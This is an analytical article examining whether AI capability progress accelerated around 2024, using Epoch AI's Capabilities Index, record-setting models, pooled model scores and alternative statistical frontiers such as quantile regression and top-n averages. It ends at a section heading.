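Epoch reports that its conclusions don't change substantially without the pre-2023 models. In an earlier analysis, Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the index, fitted a bent line with and without such models. Using only data from 2023 onwards, they found a break in April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times as steep. Adding the older data moved the break to mid-2024 and lowered the ratio to about 1.7. The slopes from 2023 onwards were 0.352 and 0.689 a year in their units. Judging by the two models that fix the ECI scale, one of their units equals about 24 ECI points, so these slopes correspond to 8.4 and 16.4 points a year. They are close to Epoch's 8.3 and 15.5, which suggests the arithmetic is right but isn't independent confirmation, because both analyses apply the same method to largely the same scores.

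### A gradual curve instead of a break

Epoch compared the bent line only with a straight one, and says it left a comparison with smooth exponential growth for later. If progress had sped up gradually, a line with one bend would still fit better than a straight one, and the analyst would find a breakpoint even though nothing special happened on that date.

The parabola in the table above describes this kind of gradual acceleration. Its slope rises steadily from 6 points a year in December 2021 to 16 in November 2025. The evidence ratio favors the bent line over the parabola by 3.4, but only by 1.6 with the small-sample correction. We therefore can't tell from the 17 records whether the slope changed suddenly in 2024 or rose steadily over four years.

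The bent line forecasts a steady gain of about 15 points a year, while the parabola forecasts a yearly gain that itself grows by about 2.6 points each year. Epoch AI says in its introduction to the method that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break. It reports that its April 2026 test added several smooth curves and judged them by how well they predicted later models.

### How soon such a method could notice a speed-up

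Ho and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the true answer. They simulated models whose ability rises along a straight line until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then rises faster, while benchmark difficulty keeps growing at the old rate. They generated benchmark scores from these abilities and added noise. Then they estimated capabilities from the scores alone and fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold.

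With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

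On artificial data without any acceleration, the method raised a false alarm in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would only multiply the odds of one by 2.6 (1 divided by 0.38), which would raise a probability of 50% to about 72%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation. With a threshold of 2, it wouldn't have raised an alarm about 2024, since the ratio they found was 1.95.

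The two to three months also depend on generous assumptions about the number of models. In Ho and colleagues' example, 600 models appear evenly over ten years, or 60 a year. Each is tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and they drop scores below 5% or above 95%. That is about as much testing per model as in their real data, which have 7.4 scores per model.

In practice, detection would probably take longer than the two to three months in the simulation. The simulated models lie close to a single trend, with a standard deviation of 0.05 units, or about 1.2 ECI points, so nearly every release gives information about the frontier. About 15 of them appear every three months, whereas the real frontier gained 11 record models in the 20 months after April 2024, or one or two every three months. Real laboratories also release related models and choose which benchmark scores to report, while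 the simulation assigns benchmarks at random.

### Whether the index and time horizons share a distortion

Epoch supports its estimate by pointing to METR's time horizons, whose growth sped up by 40% around October 2024. Ho and colleagues make a similar comparison with METR's original study, which found a possible change in doubling time from seven months to four, a factor of 1.75. Agreement between two measures is normally good evidence, but it is weaker if the same distortion affects both. One plausible distortion is that the tests changed at about the same time as the models.

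Ho and colleagues list the index's 39 benchmarks with their release dates. Twenty-two came out after 8 April 2024, and none came out in the four and a half months before it. Many of the new ones test coding, mathematics or long chains of reasoning, the skills that laboratories trained reasoning models to improve at. A shift in the mix of tests towards a model's strengths raises its score, so steady progress could look like an acceleration in 2024.

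The estimate of acceleration also depends on the index's scale. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so that 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and treats a change in slope as a change in the speed of progress. This assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about equally well (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). The scores therefore don't show which shape is right, but the shape determines the distances between models. A different shape would mostly preserve the ranking but could still change the slope ratio. Ho and colleagues compared how well the shapes fitted, but not the acceleration they imply.

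METR's measure has a similar weakness. Its original task set combines very short coding tasks with much longer ones, and the long tasks may separate models more sharply. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed. A model that gets 90% of steps right completes the task 35% of the time, while one that gets 95% right completes it 60% of the time. Once models have mastered the short tasks, steady improvement per step would therefore show up as faster progress. If that happened in 2024, test design would be a common cause of both breaks.

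Several results bear on this objection, but none settles it. Ho and colleagues refitted the index on 100 random selections of benchmarks and found a median speed of 0.54 units a year, almost the same as their main estimate of 0.55. The average speed is therefore robust, but this doesn't establish that the bend is. They also compared benchmarks that leading laboratories report in their own publications with ones they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress and could be due to chance, so tuning to famous tests is unlikely to explain much. However, all the benchmarks in that comparison date from 2024 or later, so it can't reveal the effect of replacing older tests with newer ones.

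WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration when Epoch AI tested it separately. This is what we would expect if the objection is right, since WeirdML doesn't switch tests midway. Epoch offers another explanation. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not targeted that setting. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

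Even if the mix of tests explains part of the bend, the gains in coding and mathematics may be real. The disagreement is then about whether those gains amount to faster progress in general. A direct test would be to rebuild the index from benchmarks that have scores for many models from both before and after April 2024, and that are neither too easy nor too hard for either group, and check whether the bend remains.

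## GPT-4's year in the lead and the move to frequent small releases

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no model beat its ECI score until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024, 352 days later. In July 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 further leaders between that day and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Analysts measure today's pace against a slow early period, and GPT-4's year makes up much of that period, so how they treat this one model greatly affects the acceleration they estimate.

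### How secure GPT-4's lead was

In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and the best 2023 model from any other laboratory, Anthropic's Claude Instant, scores 121.1. GPT-4 therefore did lead in 2023, but when its lead ended is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo missed the record by 0.2 points. Epoch's table dates that model to 25 January 2024, although it is labelled November 2023. A slightly different estimate would have ended GPT-4's lead at least five weeks earlier.

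Claude 3 Opus then took the lead by only 0.3 points, while GPT-4's 90% interval is more than nine points wide. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and says that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

A strict version of that rule requires a new model's whole 90% interval to lie above that of the last accepted record. In the September table, six of the 17 later records pass: o1-mini, o1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5, which anchors the scale, has no interval. Under this version, GPT-4 leads for 548 days, until o1-mini, and the later changes come 96 to 120 days apart. The strict rule excludes too much, since two models can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap. But under either rule, GPT-4 leads for at least five times as long as a typical successor.

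### Records per year

The September table gives these counts for the frontier as a whole, with reasoning and non-reasoning models on one list:

| Period | New records | Total gain in ECI points | Average gain per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March to 31 December 2023 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2024 | 6 | 16.5 | 2.7 |
| 2025 | 7 | 12.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 January to 1 September 2026 | 4 | 7.4 | 1.9 |

Records became much more frequent in 2024, but their pace has hardly increased since. All four records of 2026 came before mid-June, and no model in the data beat Claude Fable 5 in the following 12 weeks.

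The average for 2024 combines two groups of records with very different gains. The four records from February to June gained about one point on average, while the next two, o1-mini and o1, gained 6.6 and 6.0. Records since o1 have gained 1.8 points on average. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, a gain of 1.8 points lengthens the horizon by about 28%.

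The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the recent steps as faster but smaller than those of GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. This fits the table, though the steps were smallest on average in early 2024, before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. GPT-4's step was much larger. In Epoch's extended index, which goes back to 2021, it scored 7.2 points more than GPT-3.5, released a year earlier.

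The Decoder also writes that the lead changed hands 17 times, but in the September table it moved between laboratories only nine times. In the other eight cases, an OpenAI model beat an earlier OpenAI model. Frequent records therefore reflect both rivalry between laboratories and how OpenAI divides its progress into products.

The total number of models has grown faster than the number of records. According to Epoch AI's profile *Claude Opus 4.5*, the model ranked second among 148 tracked models when Anthropic released it in November 2025. A year later it ranked 61st among 240. The index had gained 92 models in that year, after collecting 148 in almost three years. Some of that growth may reflect wider testing by Epoch, but other observers also report faster releases. Artificial Analysis (2026), which benchmarks models, wrote that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence" with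 Gemini 4 Neon, which brought only a small gain.

The record-holding model can change when Epoch AI revises its estimates, even if the models themselves stay the same. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Epoch had put Claude Fable 5 first with 161 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro second with 160. Epoch reversed the order in its July table, with 161.0 for Fable 5 and 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and restored it in September. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that seven newly tracked benchmarks had just entered the index in July. The July analysis and the September table both contain 17 records after GPT-4, but the July list ends with GPT-5.5 Pro and the September list with Fable 5.

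### What laboratories now release

Laboratories used to give each new model a new name, but now they also publish dated updates under existing names. The September data contain three versions of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024, which score 128.8, 129.1 and 129.4. Some updates bring larger gains. Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 4.3 points more than the June version, a bigger improvement than most newly named models have brought. Scores can also fall between updates. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025, 143.0 in May and 145.8 in June. Some of these changes are noise, but an analyst who counts every version gives each one a chance to set a record.

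Google also releases models as previews before their general release. Gemini 3 Pro set its record in November 2025 as a preview, so its point on the chart marks the day outsiders could first use it. Epoch lists both the 5 June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and its 17 June general release, and gives them the same score.

OpenAI released o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, stronger tiers of o3 and GPT-5, about two months after the standard versions. But it released the Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the same day as the standard ones, and they scored 1.8, 2.1 and 3.0 points higher. Without them, the standard versions would each have beaten the previous record by less than 0.3 points, so most of the progress credited to those release days came from the Pro tier.

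Several products can also share one base model. The Decoder reports, citing Anthropic, that Claude Fable 5 uses the same base model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a safeguard flags a query, the system passes the query to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In tests by Artificial Analysis, this happened in about 8% of tasks. A benchmark score for Fable 5 can therefore include answers from a weaker model and may understate what the shared base model can do.

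Release dates can lag behind the first evidence of a capability. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, and Epoch AI's trend uses the later date. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and Epoch notes that selected partners were using it before the public could. The September index has no score for any Mythos model. A trend through public scores can miss a model that is already in use, and if such delays grow, the public frontier will seem to advance more slowly than the frontier inside the laboratories.

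### Two lines instead of one bend

In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the records among reasoning models and another to the records among all other models. The line through the 13 reasoning records, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises 14 points a year. The line through the ten non-reasoning records, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises 6 points a year. An ordinary least-squares fit to the published scores gives slopes of 14.2 and 6.4, a ratio of 2.2.

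Unlike the bent line that placed a break in April 2024, Epoch's design has separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the lines need not meet. Both kinds of model appear between September 2024 and February 2025. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line starts at 137.3, while the non-reasoning line is at 132.6. The design separates this jump of almost five points from the faster growth that followed, which a continuous line can't do. It also depends on sorting models correctly. Epoch lists seven early reasoning models by name, treats every other model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning and, for simplicity, counts every later model as reasoning.

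The slope of the reasoning line changes little when the list of records does:

| Reasoning records in the fit | Number of records | Slope (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's list | 13 | 14.2 |
| Without o1-mini, the first record | 12 | 13.9 |
| Only the six clearly separated records | 6 | 13.7 |
| Pro versions left out, records recomputed | 11 | 13.2 |
| o3 dated to its announcement, records recomputed | 12 | 13.1 |

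The fourth fit replaces three of the Pro versions with the standard models released on the same day. The last fit assumes that o3 was as capable in December 2024 as the version released in April 2025, which may not be true. It also removes Gemini 2.5 Pro, because that model would no longer have set a record. These choices lower the slope by at most about one point a year. Plotting records at their release dates also avoids the false speed-up that a carried-forward series shows when releases become more frequent.

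### How much depends on GPT-4

The non-reasoning line is much less stable. Without GPT-4, its slope rises from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year, and the ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.3.

A single point can do this because it is so far in time from the others. In a least-squares fit, a point's influence grows with its distance from the average date. GPT-4 came out 352 days before the second record, while the other nine records fall within a single year. GPT-4 accounts for 58% of the summed squared distances from the average date, so the slope mainly reflects the difference between GPT-4 and the average of the rest.

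The non-reasoning frontier gained 0.3 points in the 352 days from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, and 11.1 points in the 364 days from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. A straight line fits the second year almost perfectly (R² of 0.99) and both years together much less well (0.79). The combined slope of 6.4 averages a flat year and a steep one, so it doesn't match the frontier's pace in either.

The usual standard errors barely reflect this. They are about 1.2 points a year for the fit with GPT-4 and 0.4 for the fit without it, although the two slopes differ by 4.4. Their calculation assumes that the records scatter randomly around a straight line, which they did not do in 2023.

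One argument for dropping GPT-4 is that its score is uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and OpenAI's June 2023 update of the same model scores 121.9. A second argument is that GPT-4 was exceptional when it appeared. The line through the other nine records, extended back to March 2023, gives 116.2, ten points below GPT-4's score. By that trend, GPT-4 came about 11 months early, which is roughly how long it led.

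Dropping it is still a choice, and one that favours a smaller acceleration. The new series begins with Claude 3 Opus, at the very end of the flat period, so it leaves out the year in which nobody improved on GPT-4. An analyst could equally extend the series backwards, to include the large step from GPT-3.5. The table shows several versions, all compared with the reasoning slope of 14.2:

| Non-reasoning records in the fit | Slope (points a year) | Ratio |
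|---|---|---|
| Epoch's ten records | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Without GPT-4 | 10.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 at the lower end of its interval | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4 at the upper end of its interval | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Meta's LLaMA-65B (February 2023) added | 9.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) added | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4 | 6.3 | 2.2 |

Measurement error in GPT-4's score alone doesn't bring the ratio down to 1.3, because the ratio is still 1.6 at the bottom of the score's interval. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 gives almost exactly Epoch's result, because the non-reasoning frontier gained only about eight points in the two years from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus. That replacement uses GPT-3.5's score of 118.6 from the extended index, where its interval is 18 points wide. With GPT-3.5 at the lower end of that interval, the fit with both models has a slope of 9.7 and a ratio of 1.5.

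The LLaMA-65B row shows the result of applying the rule for records mechanically. Meta's model has the highest score of any pre-GPT-4 model in the September data, but only because the standard index starts in 2023. Epoch starts with GPT-4, which it considers the first true frontier model in the dataset. This is a judgement, though a sensible one, since GPT-3.5 was probably better than LLaMA-65B.

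Estimates of acceleration depend on the date assigned to each model as well as its score. If OpenAI had finished GPT-4 six months before releasing it, dating the model to its completion would lower the slope to 4.8 and raise the ratio to 2.9.

Later non-reasoning models offer a rough test of the two lines. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and a separate Thinking version in November, so the July model belongs with the non-reasoning group, although Epoch's simplified rule puts it with the reasoning models. Kimi K2 scores 140.6, while the line with GPT-4 predicts 137.9 for that date and the line without GPT-4 predicts 141.3. This suggests that the steeper pace of 2024 continued for at least a few months. Adding Kimi K2 to Epoch's ten records gives a slope of 7.0 and a ratio of 2.0.

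Reasoning models have improved a little more than twice as fast as the average pace since GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, and about 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning models did in the year just before and after reasoning models arrived. The second figure is more relevant to whether reasoning training caused the acceleration, because the frontier was already rising by nearly 11 points a year without it. The same flat year also affects Epoch AI's estimate of a break in April 2024, since GPT-4 was one of only six records before the break.

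### Testing the line against later records

Epoch AI also published a forecast with a 90% prediction interval for the next record at each date up to January 2027. Epoch refitted the trend in 500 bootstrap versions of the index, each of which gave a line and a typical distance between the records and that line. It used these to make a bell-shaped distribution of possible scores for each version, averaged the 500 distributions, and took the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The resulting interval is lopsided. For 12 November 2026, it runs from 3.5 points below the trend of 168.0 to 6.0 points above it.

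OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after Epoch collected the data for the fit. In the forecast's first test, Epoch scored the model at 167, which is close to the trend value of 165.3 for that day and well within the interval of 162.0 to 170.8.

The next test was closer. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, reports a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Epoch's own pages from that month, including *GPT-5.2*, give the best score as 173 without naming the model. The difference may come from rounding or from another re-estimate of the index. A score of 173 is inside the interval, near its upper end, on any day in November after the 5th. A score of 174 is just outside on 5 November, when the upper limit is 173.7, and just inside a week later, when the limit is 174.1.

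Either score is unusually far from the trend. The November record is about five points above the line, or roughly four months ahead of it. None of the 13 records in the fit is more than 1.7 points above the line, and Astra is also about 1.7 points above it. If no other model set a record in between, the step from Astra to the November record was about six points, as large as the steps to o1-mini and o1 in 2024.

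Part of the excess may come from changes in the index. Five models from late 2025 appear in both the September table and the November pages, and their scores average about one point higher in November. If the record model's score rose by a similar amount, about four points of excess remain. Epoch's interval is probably also a little too narrow. Its formula allows for the scatter around each line, but not for the extra uncertainty of extending a line beyond its data. In a textbook calculation for the 13 records, including that uncertainty would widen the scatter part of the interval by about a fifth in mid-November.

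Globaia leaves open whether the new record marks faster progress or a single exception, and the trend line isn't yet enough to tell. Adding Astra to the 13 records raises the slope from 14.2 to 14.5 points a year, and adding a score of 173 on 10 November raises it to 15.4. The November record has about three times the effect of Astra, partly because it lies further above the line and partly because it comes at the end, where a single score affects the slope most.

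## The same index fitted to all released models

A trend line through record-setting models rests on about a dozen points, so one strong release can change its slope. An analyst can also fit a trend to all 230 scored models in Epoch AI's September 2026 table, an option that Epoch's four-way test of April 2026 left out. This trend looks very different from the frontier trend, because the typical new model improved fastest in 2023 and 2024 and has improved more slowly since.

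The table below shows the median score of the models released in the first half of each year, alongside the frontier envelope at the end of that June.

| First half of | Models released | Median score | Gain on the year before | Best score so far | Gain on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23 | 98.2 | – | 126.2 | – |
| 2024 | 31 | 119.8 | 21.6 | 130.0 | 3.8 |
| 2025 | 33 | 139.6 | 19.8 | 147.5 | 17.5 |
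| 2026 | 41 | 149.4 | 9.7 | 162.5 | 15.0 |

In the first half of 2023, the best model was 28 points ahead of the typical release. Two years later the gap was 8 points, and by mid-2026 it had widened to 13.

A least-squares fit to all 230 models, with the bend fixed at Epoch's break date of 8 April 2024, gives slopes of about 19 points a year before the break and 18 after it, a ratio of 0.9. The 18 record models in the same table give about 2 and 16, a ratio above 7. The two fits have similar slopes after the break and differ mainly before it, where the record line has only two models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The full set of models slowed later, and with the bend at 1 July 2025 its slopes are about 20 and 12, a ratio of 0.6.

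### How a changing mix bends the line

A line fitted to all released models can get steeper or flatter even when every kind of model improves at a steady rate. Suppose laboratories release ten models a year, a mix of flagships, cheap versions that score 10 points below the flagships, and small models that score 25 points below them. Each kind improves by 12 points a year, and only the number of each kind changes.

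| Year | Flagships | Cheap versions | Small models | Flagship score | Average of all ten | Gain in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 120 | 103.0 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 132 | 121.5 | 18.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 144 | 140.0 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 156 | 149.0 | 9.0 |

The average gains 18.5 points a year while the small models disappear, and only 9 when cheap versions crowd out flagships. In general,

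gain in the average = gain of the flagships − change in the average shortfall

The shortfall is each kind of model's distance below the flagships, weighted by its share of releases. Here it falls from 17 points to 10.5 and then 4, before rising to 7 in the last year.

### What changed in Epoch's pool

Something similar happened in the real data. Developers usually state a model's size as its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Of the 23 models from the first half of 2023, 13 have names that give a size of 13 billion parameters or fewer, such as LLaMA-7B, Falcon-7B and Dolly 2.0-12b. There were 11 such models out of 31 in the first half of 2024, and none in the first half of 2025 or 2026.

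The pool also changed in its last year, when the Chinese share rose from 5 of 33 models to 18 of 41. In the first half of 2025 the median for Chinese models was almost the same as for the others (139.6 against 139.8), although it rests on only five models. A year later it was 148.3, against 154.4 for the others. The next table removes the small models and then the Chinese ones.

| Median of first-half releases | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Yearly gains |
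|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 98.2 | 119.8 | 139.6 | 149.4 | 21.6, 19.8, 9.7 |
| Without models of 13 billion parameters or fewer | 108.8 | 122.5 | 139.6 | 149.4 | 13.7, 17.2, 9.7 |
| Also without Chinese laboratories | 108.8 | 122.4 | 139.8 | 154.4 | 13.6, 17.4, 14.6 |

Small models account for about 8 of the 21.6 points that the median gained in the first year. Most of the slowdown in the last year comes from the larger share of Chinese models. With both groups excluded, the median gained 14.6 points in the year to mid-2026, almost as much as the best score did.

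The last row isn't a better estimate of progress than the first. The filters are meant to explain a pattern that was already visible, and other filters could produce other patterns. Chinese laboratories released many more models that trailed the leaders, and an estimate for the typical release should include them.

### Which models get a score

The mix of models changes partly because only widely tested models get a score. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, coverage has a "particular focus on plausibly-frontier level models". In the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI said this focus makes its coverage of smaller models "spottier".

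Small models from 2023 could qualify more easily because their developers reported results on the standard tests of the time. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 14 benchmarks with developer-reported scores, most of them older tests such as HellaSwag and PIQA, which ask common-sense questions. Developers now favour harder tests, on which a small model may have no score.

Developers still release weaker models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran benchmarks on about 2,400 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) from April 2024 to March 2026. Epoch's table has fewer than 150 models of any kind from those two years. The pooled series therefore describes the models that someone chose to test widely, and those choices have changed over time.

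The same caution applies to the newest scores. The 17 models from July and August 2026 have a median of 155.2, almost 6 points above the median for the first half of the year. The rise could mean that the slowdown is over, but only four of the 17 come from Chinese laboratories, and cheaper models from those months may enter the table later, once they have enough scores.

Even the pooled series is partly selected by score, because Epoch AI takes each model's best result on each benchmark across settings such as the amount of thinking allowed. A model tested in five settings has more chances of a lucky result than a model tested in one, so testing flagships in more settings slightly favours them.

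### Between the typical model and the record

Several methods lie between pooling everything and keeping only the records. Quantile regression fits a line that a chosen share of the models, τ, should fall below. It replaces squared errors with lopsided costs:

cost = τ × (score − line) if the model lies above the line

cost = (1 − τ) × (line − score) if the model lies below it

With τ = 0.5, the fit penalizes distances above and below the line equally, which gives a median line. With τ = 0.9, it penalizes a model above the line nine times as much as one equally far below, so the line rises until only about a tenth of the models lie above it. This method handles growing numbers of models better than a maximum does. If scores have normal noise of standard deviation s, the 90th percentile of many equally able models stays 1.28 × s above their true ability as more are added, while the best score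 keeps rising.

A top-n frontier averages the n best scores at each date:

top-n score at date t = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / n

C₁ is the highest score of any model released by time t, C₂ is the second highest, and so on. With n = 1, this is the frontier envelope. Another version fits a line to the scores of all models that ranked among the n best on their release dates.

The table shows these methods applied to Epoch's scores. The percentile and the median use models released in the first half of each year, and the other two rows use all models released by the end of June. The ratio is the yearly gain since mid-2024 divided by the gain in the year before.

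| Measure | Mid-2023 | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 | Mid-2026 | Gain to mid-2024 | Yearly gain since | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 98.2 | 119.8 | 139.6 | 149.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.7 |
| 90th percentile | 114.4 | 127.2 | 145.6 | 157.7 | 12.8 | 15.3 | 1.2 |
| Average of the top five | 117.1 | 128.0 | 146.3 | 159.8 | 10.9 | 15.9 | 1.5 |
| Best score | 126.2 | 130.0 | 147.5 | 162.5 | 3.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 |

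All four measures give 15 or 16 points a year since mid-2024, but the ratio ranges from 0.7 to 4.3, nearly all because the measures differ on the year before. GPT-4 was far ahead in 2023, so the best score hardly changed while other models caught up. Measures that give more weight to those other models therefore show faster progress in that year and less acceleration afterwards.

A high percentile still depends on the mix of models. Removing the small models raises the 90th percentile for the first half of 2023 from 114.4 to 122.3, and its ratio from 1.2 to 2.8. The average of the top five doesn't change, because no small model was among them. Top-n frontiers are therefore safer when the number of weak models in a table varies, though closely related models can fill more than one of the n places, as two versions of GPT-4 did in the top five in mid-2023.

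A third approach gives each laboratory its own line but makes the lines parallel:

score = a(laboratory) + b·t + c·max(0, t − T)

The height a differs between laboratories, while the slope b and its change c are the same for all. Only improvements within a laboratory affect the slope, so a newcomer with weak models doesn't pull the trend down. Without a bend, the common slope is

b = Σ (t − t̄)(score − average score) / Σ (t − t̄)²

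where t̄ and the average score belong to the laboratory that released the model, and the sums run over all models.

Seven laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral) released scored models in each of the three years to June 2026. Taking each laboratory's best score at the end of June 2024, 2025 and 2026 gives a common slope of 14.1 points a year. The average gain slowed mildly, from 15.2 points in the year to June 2025 to 12.9 in the year to June 2026. Individual laboratories' slopes differ, with Mistral's at 10.6 and OpenAI's at 16.5.

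Only OpenAI, Google and Meta had scored models by June 2023. Over the following year their best scores rose by 2.6, 12.5 and 12.9 points, an average of 9.3. Since then they have risen by an average of 15.1 points a year, 1.6 times as fast, which is close to the ratio for the top five. A slope ratio based on one company's models, such as Anthropic's for its own, can't separate that company's luck from the pace of the field.

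### Estimates that use these methods

Researchers have used top-n frontiers mostly for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, with data up to May 2024, defines frontier models as those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. Training compute grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 for the most notable AI models of all kinds, and 5.3-fold a year for the top ten.

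The difference was larger for language models and, as with the capability scores, the choice of models determined whether the trend had a bend. Compute for all notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017, and a steady exponential fit the data best. For the top ten language models, growth in compute slowed around mid-2020 to about 5-fold a year. Epoch attributes the slowdown to early language models being small and catching up with the largest AI systems around the time of GPT-3.

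The value of n mattered much less. Epoch AI found similar growth rates for every n from 1 to 20, and in a later breakdown of what drives compute growth, it found no significant differences between the top 5, 10 and 15. Unusual models mattered more than n. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used enormous compute to simulate games, lowers the estimated recent growth of the top ten from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year.

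Epoch AI also fitted separate lines for three companies. Compute for the top models grew 5-fold a year at OpenAI (90% interval 3 to 10), 5-fold at Google DeepMind (4 to 6) and 7-fold at Meta (5 to 10). The intervals overlap, so the growth rates could be the same, but the intervals are too wide to confirm that.

Zhang and colleagues use quantile regression to fit an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of thousands of open-weight models, with training compute rather than release date on the horizontal axis. They set τ = 0.98, which penalizes a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it. They chose a high quantile over the maximum because every model family had outliers.

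To test whether the curve moved, they fitted it to one period and checked it against the next, up to March 2025. If nothing had changed, 98% of the newer models would lie below the old curve. On four of six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of that. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, more of the newer models than expected scored above the old curve. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. At a given amount of compute, the best open models improved in mathematics but hardly at all on the other four benchmarks, where any progress came mostly from larger training runs.

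This kind of analysis is hard to extend to frontier models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found no public estimate of training compute for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every closed 2026 release in the sample.

### Arguments for and against pooling

The main advantage of pooling is that no single model affects the estimate much. Removing the March 2023 version of GPT-4 lowers the median for the first half of 2023 by 1.1 points, but it lowers the best score in mid-2023 by 4.3. Pooling also avoids most of the selection bias of the maximum and, unlike the envelope, shows how quickly abilities spread from the leading model to the rest of the market.

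The median is more robust than the least-squares line. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, from April 2023, scores 54.3, far below every other model of that half-year, with a 90% interval from 33 to 72. Removing it lowers the pooled slope before April 2024 from about 19 to about 17 points a year and raises the slope ratio from 0.9 to about 1.0. The median can still shift when one laboratory releases many sizes of the same model. The six versions of Qwen2.5-Coder lower the median for the second half of 2024 from 129.1 to 127.5.

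A more basic objection is that the pool of models isn't fixed, so the scores alone aren't enough to separate progress within each kind of model from changes in the mix. An analyst could sort models by size and laboratory before looking at their scores, then measure progress within each group. This works for flagships in the September table but not for small models, because the latest model there with a stated size of 13 billion parameters or fewer is from September 2024.

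## Epoch's four-way test of April 2026

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether its earlier finding of an acceleration depends on the measure or on the models in the trend line. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry took four measures of capability, prepared the data for each in four ways, fitted eight curves to each version and compared how well they forecast later models. On three of the four measures, progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models under all four preparations. However, three of the preparations use the same record-setting models, and none includes the full pool of released models, in which progress slowed after mid-2025.

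### The four measures

Two of the measures, the ECI and METR's 50% time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), already existed. Epoch extended the ECI back to March 2022 by adding GPT-3.5. Denain and Barry built the other two measures from models' results on individual questions.

Epoch's mathematics index combines competition-style problems (MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME) with the much harder FrontierMath and results from MathArena, an outside project. It uses the same formula as the ECI, but gives a difficulty and a slope to each question rather than to each benchmark. A question that few models have tried can end up with a slope that is far too steep, so Epoch penalised extreme values just enough that 95% of the slopes lie within a factor of ten of the median. It then fixed the scale with the same two models as the ECI.

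The fourth measure uses the second version of WeirdML. On some of its tasks a model can score well by guessing, and on others even a perfect model can't reach 100%. Epoch corrected for both:

adjusted accuracy = max(0, (accuracy − guessing rate) / (ceiling − guessing rate))

If guessing gets 10% and the ceiling is 90%, an accuracy of 50% becomes 0.5.

The measures share some of their data. Epoch AI lists MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME among the ECI's benchmarks, and WeirdML also feeds into the ECI. Finding an acceleration on both the ECI and the mathematics index is therefore weaker evidence than finding one on two separate sets of tests.

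### What interpolation corrects

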